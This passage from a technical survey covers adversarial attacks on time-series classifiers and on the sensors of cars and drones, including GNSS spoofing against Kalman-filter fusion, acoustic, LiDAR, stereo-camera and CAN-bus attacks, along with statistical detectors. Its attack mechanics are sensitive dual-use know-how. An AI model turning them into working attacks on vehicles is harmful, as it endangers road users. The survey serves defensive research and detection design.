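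Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, built an attack on this distance. Computing DTW takes about T² operations for a series of T readings, and the best matching changes as the attack proceeds, so an attacker would have to recompute it at every step. They avoid this by choosing a random matching, or path, P at the start and keeping it fixed. The attack then uses gradient descent to minimise

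L_label + α₁ · dist_P(x, x′) − α₂ · dist_diag(x, x′).

The first term falls as the classifier's output moves towards the class the attacker wants. The second keeps the altered series x′ close to x along the chosen path P. Because the DTW distance is the minimum over all paths, it can't exceed dist_P, the distance along P, so an attack within the budget along P is also within the DTW budget. The third term rewards distance along the diagonal path, which matches readings at the same time step. This pushes the attack towards series that a Euclidean budget would exclude.

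On the five multivariate datasets reported in detail, the white-box attack made the classifier output the chosen class for every input. Different paths mostly led to different altered series, which is useful for training a more robust classifier.

Belkhouja and colleagues also prove that, for the same numerical budget, the DTW neighbourhood of a series contains the whole Euclidean neighbourhood (measured by squared distance) as well as other series. They offer this as a reason to prefer DTW, but it doesn't show that the series in the DTW neighbourhood keep the original's label, because any series in the Euclidean neighbourhood that belongs to another class is in the DTW neighbourhood too. Their plot of one dataset is a better argument, since the classes separate more clearly under DTW than under Euclidean distance. Even so, they found that extreme paths, which match a few readings with very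 many, produced series that didn't resemble the original, and they had to exclude those paths.

### Statistical features instead of a norm

Belkhouja and Doppa replace the norm with a list of statistical features. Their attack, TSA-STAT, requires that

|S_i(x′) − S_i(x)| ≤ ε_i

for each feature S_i in every channel. The features are the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square and either skewness or kurtosis, which describe how lopsided and how heavy-tailed the values are. The attack builds the altered series as a polynomial of the original,

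x′ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²,

with separate coefficients for each channel and time step, and in practice a degree of 1 or 2. It adjusts the coefficients by gradient descent until the classifier gives the desired class and the features are close to their original values.

Belkhouja and Doppa claim to prove that polynomial transformations can produce altered series that added perturbations cannot. This can't be right for a single series x, because adding x′ − x to it produces any altered series x′. Polynomials do help when the attacker reuses the coefficients on many series, because the change to each series depends on its values.

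On HAPT and another human-activity dataset, WISDM, TSA-STAT made classifiers output the attacker's chosen class at least 70% of the time in most settings, even when they had been trained to resist FGSM and PGD. It succeeded less often on ChlorineConcentration and on SyntheticControl, a simulated dataset. Against an LSTM that the attack had not used, success rates varied widely, from 89% on one simulated dataset to 50% on WISDM and under 6% on handwriting trajectories.

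The features are a weak guarantee of the label, because none of them depends on the order of the readings. A window in which a car brakes evenly from 27 metres per second to a standstill has the same mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis as one in which it accelerates evenly from a standstill to 27. The root mean square is also the same, since the mean and standard deviation determine it. Belkhouja and Doppa considered autocorrelation, which depends on order because it measures how each reading relates to earlier ones, but left it out of the final list. A series can therefore match all of these features and still have unusual steps from one reading to the next, which a detector can look for.

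Indirect evidence suggests that the altered series mostly still belong to their original classes. Adding TSA-STAT's altered series to the training data, under their original labels, didn't lower accuracy on clean data and sometimes raised it, for instance from 90% to 97% for one network on the SyntheticControl dataset. Training on examples from FGSM, PGD or similar attacks often lowered accuracy on clean data.

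TSA-STAT comes with its own certificate. The procedure adds random Gaussian noise to a series thousands of times, once with its average shifted by μ and once with an average of zero, and counts how often the classifier gives each class. From the shares p₁ and p₂ of the two most common classes it computes a bound δ on the shift. The formula has the form

δ² = max over α of (2 / (α · Σ)) · K(p₁, p₂, α),

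where Σ is the sum of the entries of the noise's covariance matrix, α is a parameter to optimise, and K grows with the gap between p₁ and p₂. About 28% of the WISDM test series received a bound of at least 1.

Belkhouja and Doppa describe this as a guarantee for any altered series whose mean stays within δ of the original. That can't hold in general, because their own attack changes the class while barely changing the mean. At most, the calculation covers the most common prediction when the noise has a shifted mean. The formula also appears to invert the covariance Σ. For one channel with noise variance σ², the divergence used in the proof is αμ²/2σ², so Σ belongs in the numerator. At a variance of 0.1, this error alone would make δ ten times too large.

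### Smooth perturbations

The sawtooth that BIM leaves is a problem for an attacker, and Pialla and colleagues designed an attack without it, first published in *Smooth Perturbations for Time Series Adversarial Attacks* (2022). It looks for the perturbation r that minimises

−μ · KL(f(x), f(x + r)) + α‖r‖₂ + λ Σ|r_i − r_(i+1)|.

The smooth attack's objective has three terms. The first rewards changing the classifier's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence. The second keeps the perturbation small, and the third penalises jumps between neighbouring values. On the 128 UCR datasets, the smooth attack fooled a convolutional classifier about as often as BIM overall. The same attack without the third term did better on almost every dataset, so jagged changes seem to help the attack.

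Smoothness also made the attack harder to detect. In tests by Sokerin and colleagues, the discriminators' average F1 score was about 0.36 against the smooth attack, compared with 0.76 against the iterative FGSM. However, the smooth attack did less damage to the classifiers. Sokerin and colleagues then designed an attack that tries to evade the discriminator directly.

Pialla and colleagues measure roughness with the average of (x_(t−1) − 2x_t + x_(t+1))², which is zero for a straight line. A detector could use the same measure, but it would need the clean signal's roughness for comparison. For the five satellite speeds in the earlier table, the roughness is 0.042. The alternating perturbation happens to cancel the noise and lowers the roughness to 0.001. The same perturbation with its signs reversed would raise the roughness to 0.16. A detector should therefore flag readings that are unusually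 smooth as well as those that are unusually rough.

Pialla and colleagues tested whether altered series kept their true classes by giving each one the class of its nearest neighbour under DTW, on about twenty datasets. For most datasets, including the engine recordings in FordB, the class usually stayed the same. For three, every altered series was assigned to a single class, and the researchers conclude that the true classes had changed. However, nearest-neighbour classification may be unreliable here, since Karim and colleagues fooled a classifier of this kind. A problem with the scaling of the data could also put every series in the same class.

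### Perturbations shaped by frequency

A Fourier transform splits a series into oscillations of different frequencies, and attackers can choose which to alter. *Improving Robustness of time series classifier* (Sarkar, Raj and Iyengar, 2019) describes an early method that leaves the strongest frequencies, which together hold 90% of the signal's energy, unchanged and alters up to three quarters of the rest. This preserves the main shape of the series, so the label is probably still correct unless the class depends on faint detail. A detector could look for unusual energy in the normally weak frequencies.

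Coda and colleagues take the opposite approach and keep the perturbation to frequencies that the original signal already contains. Their training procedure penalises the attack whenever it more than doubles the strength of any frequency. They compared their attack with FGSM and one other by filtering out high frequencies before classification. On the speech commands, the other attacks' success rate fell from 40% to below 20% with the strongest filters, while theirs stayed at 32% or more. On voltage recordings from household devices, their attack's success rate averaged 82%, while the others' fell from 70% to below 40%.

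This attack was also harder to detect by lightly distorting the input and checking whether the model's output changes. The detection method's area under the ROC curve was between 0.52 and 0.60, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, compared with 0.65 to 0.95 for the other attacks.

In the distortion test, the perturbation had a tenth of the signal's power (a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels), ten times the share in Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar's experiments. Coda and colleagues also report that the attack transfers to a speech-to-text system, but it changed 51% of correct outputs there, compared with 48% for random noise. They didn't test whether people could still recognise the words. More recently, *Fre-CW* (2025) used a frequency-based loss to attack forecasting models.

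Frequency analysis can also reveal attacks that are hard to see in the time domain. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) explains that slow attacks stand out in the frequency domain, while short ones are hard to detect there because their energy spreads over many frequencies. This method should work best in a plant that runs in regular cycles. A car's real speed also changes slowly, so a slow false drift occupies the same frequencies, and filtering out the drift would remove the real motion too.

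### Channels tied together by physics

A vehicle's sensor channels are more tightly linked than the three colour channels of a pixel. Acceleration is the rate of change of speed, and the wheel sensors and satellite receiver measure the same motion. A pixel's colour channels are related, but no law determines one from the other two.

An attacker can exploit these links between series. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) describes an attack that shifts the forecast of one series by altering a few of the other series the model uses, while leaving the target series unchanged. Checking only the series whose forecast looks wrong would not reveal the attack.

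The links also help the defender, because a change to one channel can contradict another. TSA-STAT limits the features of each channel separately and has no term for the relations between channels, so it could produce accelerometer and gyroscope readings that no real device would produce together. The alternating speed perturbation implies rapid changes of acceleration that an accelerometer would not have measured. A constant offset of 0.05 metres per second implies no acceleration, so only another measurement of speed could expose it, but the wheel and satellite speeds already differ by more than that without an attack.

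## How attackers reach the sensor streams of cars and drones

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers edited numbers in a file. An attacker targeting a vehicle has to produce the false numbers through a radio signal, sound, light, an object near the road or a message on the vehicle's network. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists 50 well-known attack methods and marks only two as physical: BIM and a method that optimises a perturbation over many viewing conditions at once. The list was compiled to cover digital attacks, so a low share is expected, but the methods not marked as physical include FGSM and PGD.

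Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. Much of their analysis concerns precision, which is how closely the attacker controls the sensor error, and continuity, which is how reliably that error persists from one reading to the next. Continuity matters because filters and tracking software correct brief errors. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only 4 against sensor fusion, which many systems use to combine data from several sensors into one estimate.

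FGSM and BIM shift each reading up or down individually, which takes more precision than most physical attacks allow. Satellite spoofing, for example, is often accurate only to within metres, so an attacker could hardly use it to add and subtract a few centimetres on alternate readings. The errors that physical attacks can introduce are coarser and last longer, such as a slow drift, a constant offset, a frozen value or an object that stays in view.

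### Satellite positioning

A satellite spoofer transmits counterfeit signals stronger than the real ones, so the receiver calculates a position the attacker chose. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) covers three kinds of false series. In one, the reported position freezes while the car keeps moving. In another, the reported path mirrors the real one, so a right turn looks like a left turn. In the third, the reported position drifts slowly while the car stands still.

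Researchers recorded real drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and edited the attacks into the data afterwards. Their detector compares the satellite path with camera images and motion readings. It caught every mirrored turn and every false drift, and was right on 88% to 93% of the frozen positions. They left out attacks in which the position drifts but the manoeuvre stays the same, which are probably harder to catch.

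The difference between a jump and a drift matters because self-driving cars usually combine satellite fixes with other sensors in a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next position x from the inertial sensors, then moves it part of the way towards each new measurement z. In one dimension,

x_new = x + K(z − x), with K = P / (P + R),

where P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement. The filter treats the measurement as an outlier if (z − x)² / (P + R) exceeds a threshold, usually 3.841. A large jump fails this test, while a small offset passes and shifts the estimate a little.

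An offset in the satellite fixes can shift the estimate further when the filter is less certain of its prediction. Suppose the fixes have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. If the prediction's standard deviation is 5 centimetres, the largest offset that passes the test is about 40 centimetres, which moves the estimate by just over 2 centimetres. If the prediction's standard deviation is also 20 centimetres, an offset of 55 centimetres passes and moves the estimate by 28 centimetres.

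In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found the same weakness in the filter of Apollo, self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Each second, Apollo receives one satellite fix, five LiDAR-based positions and 200 inertial readings. The researchers searched a recorded four-minute drive for the most damaging false satellite fixes in each ten-second window. In 76% of the windows, no sequence of fixes could move the position estimate by 0.9 metres, the minimum needed to put a car off a local road, because the LiDAR positions kept correcting it.

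In 14% of the windows, however, the estimate moved by more than two metres. The deviation grew exponentially until the estimate was so far from the LiDAR positions that the filter rejected them as outliers. This happened when both the filter and the LiDAR-based positioning were relatively uncertain. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, the largest deviation was under 8 centimetres.

Their attack, FusionRipper, probes for such a period and then increases the false offset faster and faster. They tested it on six recorded drives, allowing two minutes per attack. On every drive, the estimate moved far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. These figures use the attack settings that worked best for each drive. When the researchers chose the settings in advance,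 the average success rates were 84.2% for leaving the road and 80.7% for entering the oncoming lane. They also assumed that the attacker follows the car and tracks its position accurately, though moderate spoofing errors changed the success rates by less than 4%.

The car's estimated position can look normal during this attack. The car steers to keep its estimate in the middle of the lane, so when the estimate drifts to the right, the car moves to the left and the estimate returns to the centre. Detecting the attack therefore requires a measurement that the attacker doesn't control. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes using the camera's view of the lane markings, and describes FusionRipper as the only known attack to defeat this kind of fusion. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues have since presented a successor in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025),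 which Aldeen and colleagues cite as further evidence that attackers can exploit weaknesses in timing and filtering.

### Inertial sensors

Accelerometers in phones, cars and drones typically contain a tiny mass on springs, and the chip calculates acceleration from how far the mass moves. Sound at the right frequency also moves the mass. Researchers had already used sound to disable gyroscopes, and in *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues tried to control an accelerometer's output. They made one sensor produce a signal that spelled "WALNUT", according to Tom's Hardware's *'Walnut' Attack Uses Sound To Trick Sensors*, and disrupted the steering of a toy car controlled by a phone's accelerometer.

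Sampling can turn a fast vibration into a plausible slow signal. If the mass vibrates 2,000 times a second and the chip takes 100 readings a second, every reading catches the vibration at the same point in its cycle, so the false readings are constant. At 2,001 vibrations a second, the readings form a wave with a period of one second. Chips usually filter out fast vibrations before sampling, so the effect depends on how well the filter works. A navigation system integrates acceleration twice to get position, so even a constant error of 0.1 metres per second squared puts the position off by five metres after ten seconds.

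Drones are more exposed to acoustic attacks than cars because they need inertial readings to stay level, and their control loops can run 400 times a second. But the sound source has to be close and well aimed, and background noise, shielding and how the sensor is mounted all affect the result, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out. Some flight controllers carry several inertial sensors with different resonant frequencies, so that one tone is less likely to disturb them all.

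### LiDAR and radar

A LiDAR measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, and each sweep produces a cloud of points. An attacker who fires laser pulses at the sensor can add points that look like a car, or hide a real one. A false object then suddenly appears in the list of detected objects over time, or a real one vanishes from it.

Ghost objects are hard to create at close range, where a real object would reflect many points. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider it difficult within about five metres of a modern sensor. Hiding a real object also gets harder as it gets closer. One study that used physical objects rather than lasers hid a target as close as five metres from certain LiDAR setups, but the effect weakened as the target came nearer. Instead of a close ghost, an attacker might create a more distant one that moves towards the car's path, because the car's software would predict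 a collision and could brake early.

Any such attack has to succeed on many consecutive sweeps. If each sweep succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of 5 successes in a row is 59% and the chance of 20 is 12%. At ten sweeps a second, a ghost object would probably flicker within two seconds. A detector can look for this flicker, although tracking software may help the attacker by filling in the gaps.

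Radar attacks also create, hide or move objects. An attacker must swamp the victim's receiver to hide an object, and must keep transmitting a consistent sequence of false echoes to move one. Radar measures both distance and closing speed, so comparing the two can expose a false object. If the distance shrinks by 10 metres in a second while the measured closing speed is 5 metres per second, one of the measurements must be wrong. The review's examples of radar spoofing cause wrong detections only in systems that rely on radar alone.

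### Cameras

Software turns a camera stream into a time series by extracting quantities such as the distance to the car ahead. Light can distort that series for a fraction of a second. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* reports that researchers had to project an image for about 125 milliseconds before Mobileye's driver-assistance system reacted, and for about 400 milliseconds before Tesla's did. Some drones hold position using downward-facing cameras, which have a similar weakness. Projected light can create features that seem to stand still, causing the drone to drift.

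Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, attacked stereo cameras, which estimate depth from two images. A nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one at almost the same position. The depth is

Z = fB / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and d the shift between the images in pixels. Regular stripes cause trouble because the software can match a stripe in one image with its neighbour in the other. If fB is 100, for example, a true shift of 4 pixels means a depth of 25 metres. Matching the wrong stripe could double the shift to 8 pixels and halve the depth to 12.5.

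In the driving scenario described in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. With one commercial camera, they could make an obstacle seem up to 12 metres closer or 20 metres farther away. In a real-world driving test, half a second of attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving system. In a simulator, the attack was feasible at up to 40 kilometres per hour. Ordinary repeating patterns such as fences can cause the same error, so a detector that recognises this error has found a dangerous reading but not necessarily an attacker.

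The estimated distance would drop suddenly, stay low for half a second and then return. This change is large and simple, which probably helps the attack work in the physical world. But repeated textures don't always work there. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that textures that fooled stereo systems in digital tests did poorly as physical patches.

### The vehicle's internal network

An attacker who can send messages on the CAN bus can falsify readings without disturbing a sensor. The original CAN standard has no way to verify who sent a message, so a receiver may accept a false speed reading along with the real ones. If the real sender keeps transmitting, the series switches between true and false values. An attacker who silences the real sender, or controls a device that relays its messages, can make the false series as smooth as they like.

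This route gives a perturbation computed with FGSM or BIM the best chance of arriving unchanged, but rounding can still destroy it. For example, if the network encodes speed in steps of 0.1 metres per second, a change of 0.03 often disappears and sometimes becomes a full step. An attacker can also delay readings instead of altering them. In a test by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, a system that fused camera and LiDAR data missed a vehicle ten metres ahead when the LiDAR data arrived one second late.

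### Another car's past path

A self-driving car records the recent positions of nearby vehicles and uses them to predict where each will go. Without falsifying any sensor readings, an attacker can drive one of those vehicles along a slightly altered path chosen to make the prediction wrong. Of the attacks on driving, this one most resembles a perturbed time series, with the vehicle's past path as the series x and the change to its positions as the perturbation η.

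Small changes can matter because the model extends them into the future. Suppose a car has been driving straight ahead, but its last recorded position is 0.2 metres to the left of the one recorded half a second earlier. The car then seems to be moving sideways at 0.4 metres per second. A model that continued this motion would put the car 1.4 metres to the left of its original path three seconds later, which looks like the start of a lane change.

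The attacker must also be able to drive the altered path. At ten positions a second, a path that alternates between 0.2 metres left and 0.2 metres right would need a sideways acceleration of 80 metres per second squared, about eight times gravity. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) therefore uses a version of PGD with kinematic constraints, which keep the path consistent with how vehicles move.

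Qingzhao Zhang, the lead author of the 2025 review, published an attack of this kind with other colleagues in 2022, showing that an attacker could drive a real vehicle along a computed path that leads the victim to a wrong prediction and an unsafe decision. Keeping the prediction wrong over six successive frames was much harder than making it wrong once. Zhang, Luo and colleagues now describe two obstacles: a driver may not follow the computed path closely enough, and a single wrong prediction may not last long enough to cause harm.

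Altering a path can also change the manoeuvre itself. If the altered path really is the start of a lane change, a model that predicts a lane change is correct. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) tries to avoid this by also controlling the attacker's future path. In its most dangerous scenario, the attacker's car hits the victim after the victim's model predicted that the attacker would pass safely. *DTP-Attack* (2026) adapts the attack to a black-box setting in which the attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded and gets no score showing how close it came.

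Results on a prediction model may not carry over to a complete car. Apollo uses the neural network attacked in 2022 only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. It also smooths recorded paths and may make no prediction for objects that move too slowly. An earlier physical demonstration placed objects around a parked car to make the victim vehicle predict that the parked car would move, but Apollo would not have predicted a path for a parked car.

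Satellite spoofing could cause the same error, because a car uses its own position to place other vehicles on the map. In an experiment on recorded driving data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues shifted the car's estimated position by less than a metre, and the model wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. Checking the satellite readings might reveal the spoofing. If an attacker physically drives the altered path, however, every sensor reading is correct, and a detector can only check whether the driving looks unusual.

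### How many readings a detector gets

The half-second in the stereo-camera test is a rough limit on how long a detector can take. The table shows how many readings fall within that time, and within the two shorter times measured for projected images, at several sampling rates. The rate of 30 frames a second is typical for a camera.

| Readings per second | Example | 0.125 s | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
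| 1 | Satellite fixes in Apollo | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| 5 | LiDAR-based positions in Apollo | 0–1 | 2 | 2–3 |
| 10 | Satellite fixes in comma2k19 | 1–2 | 4 | 5 |
| 30 | Camera | 3–4 | 12 | 15 |
| 50 | Wheel speed on the CAN bus | 6–7 | 20 | 25 |
| 200 | Inertial unit in Apollo | 25 | 80 | 100 |

For the stereo attack, the detector has about 15 camera frames. The 100 inertial readings help little because an inertial unit doesn't measure the distance to the car ahead. A LiDAR does, and at ten sweeps a second it would provide five comparisons. The detector can't use the whole half-second, since it has to raise the alarm before the car brakes. Sabir and colleagues' detector needed up to four steps to notice satellite spoofing. At ten steps a second, four steps would take 0.4 seconds, leaving 0.1 seconds.

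A detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious readings in a row. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of clean frames at 30 frames a second, which is about 1,080 false alarms an hour. If it waits for three flagged frames in a row, and errors in different frames are independent, that falls to about one false alarm every nine hours, with a delay of a tenth of a second. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because the scene hardly changes between neighbouring frames, so their errors are often related. If a sensor takes only five readings a second, a whole attack may span just two readings, too few to trigger the alarm.

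In a long window, a short attack affects only a small share of the readings. Half a second of false readings would fill only an eighth of the four-second windows that Aldeen and colleagues use. A long window makes more sense for a slow attack such as FusionRipper. In Apollo, a 35-second window would contain 35 satellite fixes and 175 LiDAR-based positions, although the early false fixes differ little from normal ones. A vehicle probably needs both a fast check for sudden changes and a slow one for drift.

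### Attacks outside the laboratory

Interference with satellite positioning is common. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, about 57 a day, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (November 2026). The same article cites a separate estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. BNN.LV's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026) reported hundreds of disruptions in Latvian airspace.

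Many of these events may be jamming, which blocks the signal, rather than spoofing, which replaces it. Jamming is easier to notice because readings go missing, but it can still be dangerous. Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) describes a medical evacuation plane that crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after a military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS.

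In *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (November 2026), the US Government Accountability Office attributes more than 230 delayed departures around Dallas in 2022 to spoofing. The office says attacks are increasing in the Middle East, Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and the Baltic region. It also found that the US aviation regulator does not continuously monitor for such interference and can investigate incidents only after someone reports them. The true number of US incidents could therefore be higher than the number recorded.

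These figures concern aircraft, but ships have been affected too. Shen and colleagues cite an investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events involving 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia from 2016 onwards. Interference that affects everyone in an area is very different from FusionRipper, which targets one car and adjusts the false position every second. The aviation and shipping figures show that false satellite signals are a realistic threat, but they don't measure how often anyone has tried a precise attack on a self-driving car.

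The attacks described above on inertial sensors, LiDAR, radar, cameras and path prediction were all experiments by researchers, not documented attacks on vehicles in service. Techtime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* (2026) reports that the security company Upstream counted 494 automotive cyber incidents in 2025, but that total isn't limited to attacks on sensors, so it doesn't show whether any sensor attacks took place. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because half a second of false depth readings could easily be mistaken for an ordinary perception error.

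## Detecting attacks from the statistics of the signal

Perturbations such as BIM's sawtooth make a series rougher or less regular than a clean one. A detector can look for these traces in the readings without access to the targeted classifier and without examples of attacks, which few operators have.

Most detectors of this kind compute a few numbers, called features, for each window of the signal. The designer fits a normalcy model to the features of clean recordings, and the detector flags any new window whose features fall outside the region that the model treats as normal.

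The usual normalcy model is a one-class support vector machine. It treats the features of each window as the coordinates of a point and draws a boundary around most of the clean points. Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023), in *DODEM*, describe it as finding the smallest sphere that encloses the training data. The sphere exists in a transformed space, so in terms of the original features the boundary can have almost any shape. For a new point z, the model computes

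s(z) = Σ αᵢ · exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²) − ρ

and flags the window if s(z) is negative. Each zᵢ is a clean training point, and its term is large only when z lies close to it. The constant γ sets how quickly a training point's influence fades with distance. Training determines the weights αᵢ and the threshold ρ.

The designer must also choose a parameter ν, which caps the share of training points that may fall outside the boundary. Raising ν tightens the boundary, which catches more attacks but also flags more clean windows. The two detectors tested on the UCR archive, one from 2020 and one from 2023, both use ν = 0.1. They therefore treat up to a tenth of their clean training data as outliers, and will flag about a tenth of new clean series if these resemble the training data.

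### Complexity and chaos

Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data*, applied this method to FGSM and BIM, using measures of complexity and chaos as features. According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, the detector uses sample entropy and detrended fluctuation analysis. Gungor and colleagues, who later used similar measures, argue that they should work because even a small perturbation makes a signal more complex, and the perturbation itself looks chaotic.

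Sample entropy measures how often two matching stretches of a signal still match after one more reading. Two stretches of w consecutive readings match if all their corresponding readings differ by less than a tolerance r, usually 0.2 times the standard deviation of the series. If B is the number of matching pairs and A is the number that still match when both stretches are extended by one reading, the sample entropy is −ln(A/B).

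For example, with w = 2, the eight readings 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 contain six stretches of two readings that are followed by a third. Three are (1, −1) and three are (−1, 1), which makes six matching pairs. All six pairs still match when the third reading is included. If an attacker raises the fifth reading from 1 to 1.3, the stretches that contain it no longer match the others, because the change of 0.3 exceeds the tolerance of about 0.21.

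| | Clean | Fifth reading raised |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs of length 2 (B) | 6 | 2 |
| Matching pairs of length 3 (A) | 6 | 1 |
| Sample entropy, −ln(A/B) | 0 | 0.69 |

The usual tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations happens to be well suited to detecting the usual attack, which has ε = 0.1. On a z-normalised series, that attack can push two equal readings 0.2 standard deviations apart, so many pairs that used to match now narrowly fail to. With ε = 0.02, equal readings would end up at most 0.04 standard deviations apart, and far fewer matches would break.

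Detrended fluctuation analysis measures how far a series wanders from straight-line trends. It first computes a running total of the deviations from the mean, X_t = Σ(x_i − x̄) for all i up to t. It then cuts this running total into pieces of w readings and fits a straight line to each piece. The result is the typical distance from those lines,

F(w) = √( (1/T) · Σ (X_t − X̂_t)² ),

where X̂_t is the value of the fitted line at step t and T is the length of the series.

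Sample entropy and fluctuation seem to complement each other. In one series of 128 readings that Kim and colleagues examined, BIM raised the sample entropy from 0.08 to 0.30 but the fluctuation only from 0.08 to 0.11. Another attack, which made large changes to four readings, left the sample entropy at 0.08 and raised the fluctuation to 0.12.

Abdu-Aguye and colleagues tested their detector on the attacked versions of the UCR datasets published by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues. They mixed clean series with series altered by FGSM, by BIM or by both, and reported an accuracy of up to 97%, which is about as high as the setting of ν allows. A detector that flags every attacked series and a tenth of the clean ones scores 95% if half the series are clean, and 96.7% if a third are, as in the mixture with both attacks. Later papers disagree about how typical this accuracy was. Santana, Silva and colleagues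 (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Examples in Regression Tasks*, put it at 90% on most datasets, while Kim and colleagues put it above 90% on "several".

The detector produced no usable result on 13 of the 85 datasets because the features took degenerate values. Sample entropy is a likely cause, since −ln(A/B) is undefined when no pairs match, and short or noisy series have few matches. A window of 20 readings of pure noise would contain, on average, about two matching pairs of length 2 and 0.2 of length 3, so the measure would usually be undefined. Smooth signals such as a car's speed produce more matches, but a detector for vehicles would still need a rule for windows without any.

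Kim and colleagues later tested how much information these features contain by training an ordinary support vector machine on both clean and attacked examples. A detector trained this way should do better than a normalcy model. They report 55 UCR datasets on which detection was better than chance. Average accuracy was 85% to 88% for FGSM and 78% to 87% for BIM, depending on which network the attacker targeted. Even with training on attacks, perturbations were harder to find in noisy series than in smooth ones. Accuracy was at least 98% on OliveOil, a set of smooth food spectra, 75% to 99% on the engine recordings in FordA, and only 56% to 64% on ShapeletSim, whose simulated series are mostly noise. They also designed an attack that leaves both measures almost unchanged.

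### Solar panels and aircraft engines

Santana and colleagues applied this method to a real sensor stream instead of archive series, using the output of a solar power plant in Londrina, Brazil, recorded every 15 minutes. A neural network forecasts the plant's output from windows of past readings, and the attacker uses FGSM to make the forecasts wrong. The detector computes eleven features per window, including the mean, the maximum, entropy, the fluctuation measure and the Hurst exponent, which describes how long past movements in a series stay correlated with later ones. When the detector flags a window, the system forecasts from the most recent window that passed instead. The detector's average F1 score was close to 90%, and replacing the flagged windows greatly reduced the forecast errors caused by the attack.

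Reusing an old window of data suits a solar plant better than a car, because at 27 metres per second a position reading that is one second old is off by 27 metres.

Gungor and colleagues worked with simulated aircraft engines, each with 21 sensors, and models that predict how long an engine will run before it fails. Their 37 features include the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly two nearly identical states drift apart, and 25 features that a neural network learned by compressing and reconstructing clean data. They compared the one-class support vector machine with the local outlier factor, which checks whether clean points are sparser around the new point than around its neighbours. On F2, which resembles F1 but gives more weight to the detection rate, the local outlier factor averaged 89% and the support vector machine 63%. Both detectors tested on the UCR archive use the support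 vector machine, so they might have done better with a different normalcy model.

These scores are optimistic, because Gungor and colleagues report the best of six settings for each test, and an operator couldn't identify the best setting without knowing which windows were under attack. On one engine dataset, the local outlier factor's F2 score fell from 98% when 20% of the test data was adversarial to 78% when 1% was. Gungor and colleagues conclude that the classifiers struggle to recognise rare attacks, but F2, like F1, falls as attacks become rarer even if the detector's error rates stay the same. A detector that caught every attack and flagged 1.4% of clean data would score about 99% in the first case and 78% in the second.

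The number of operating conditions may matter more for vehicles. The local outlier factor reached 100% on the simplest engine dataset, which has one operating condition, but only 80% on the most complex, which has six. A car on motorways, in towns, on hills and in car parks has many more kinds of normal behaviour, and a boundary wide enough to include them all lets an attacker alter the signal more without being detected.

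### Recurrence plots

The 2023 detector from Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar uses recurrence plots instead of measures of chaos. It processes each series as follows:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of readings, R(t, u) = |x(t) − x(u)|, and treat the resulting square table as an image.
2. Make two altered copies of the image, one by morphological opening and one by morphological closing.
3. Normalise each of the three images locally, so that each value shows how far it departs from its surroundings.
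4. Fit a bell-shaped curve with two parameters to the values in each image.
5. Pass the six parameters to a one-class support vector machine.

Opening removes small bright details. It replaces each value with the smallest in its neighbourhood, then replaces each result with the largest in its neighbourhood. With a neighbourhood of three values, the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) becomes all zeros. The row (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) shrinks to (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and then grows back to its original form. Closing reverses the order of the two steps, which fills narrow gaps, so (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) becomes all ones.

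These operations should barely affect the plot of a clean series but suppress or amplify the small artefacts that an attack leaves. The fitted parameters should then differ more between the three images when the series contains a perturbation. But a real jolt that lasts a single reading, such as one from a speed bump, also leaves a narrow mark in the plot, and opening would remove that too. The detector uses all six parameters rather than the differences between images because datasets react differently to opening and closing.

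The local normalisation comes from research on image quality. It computes

(R − μ) / (σ + C),

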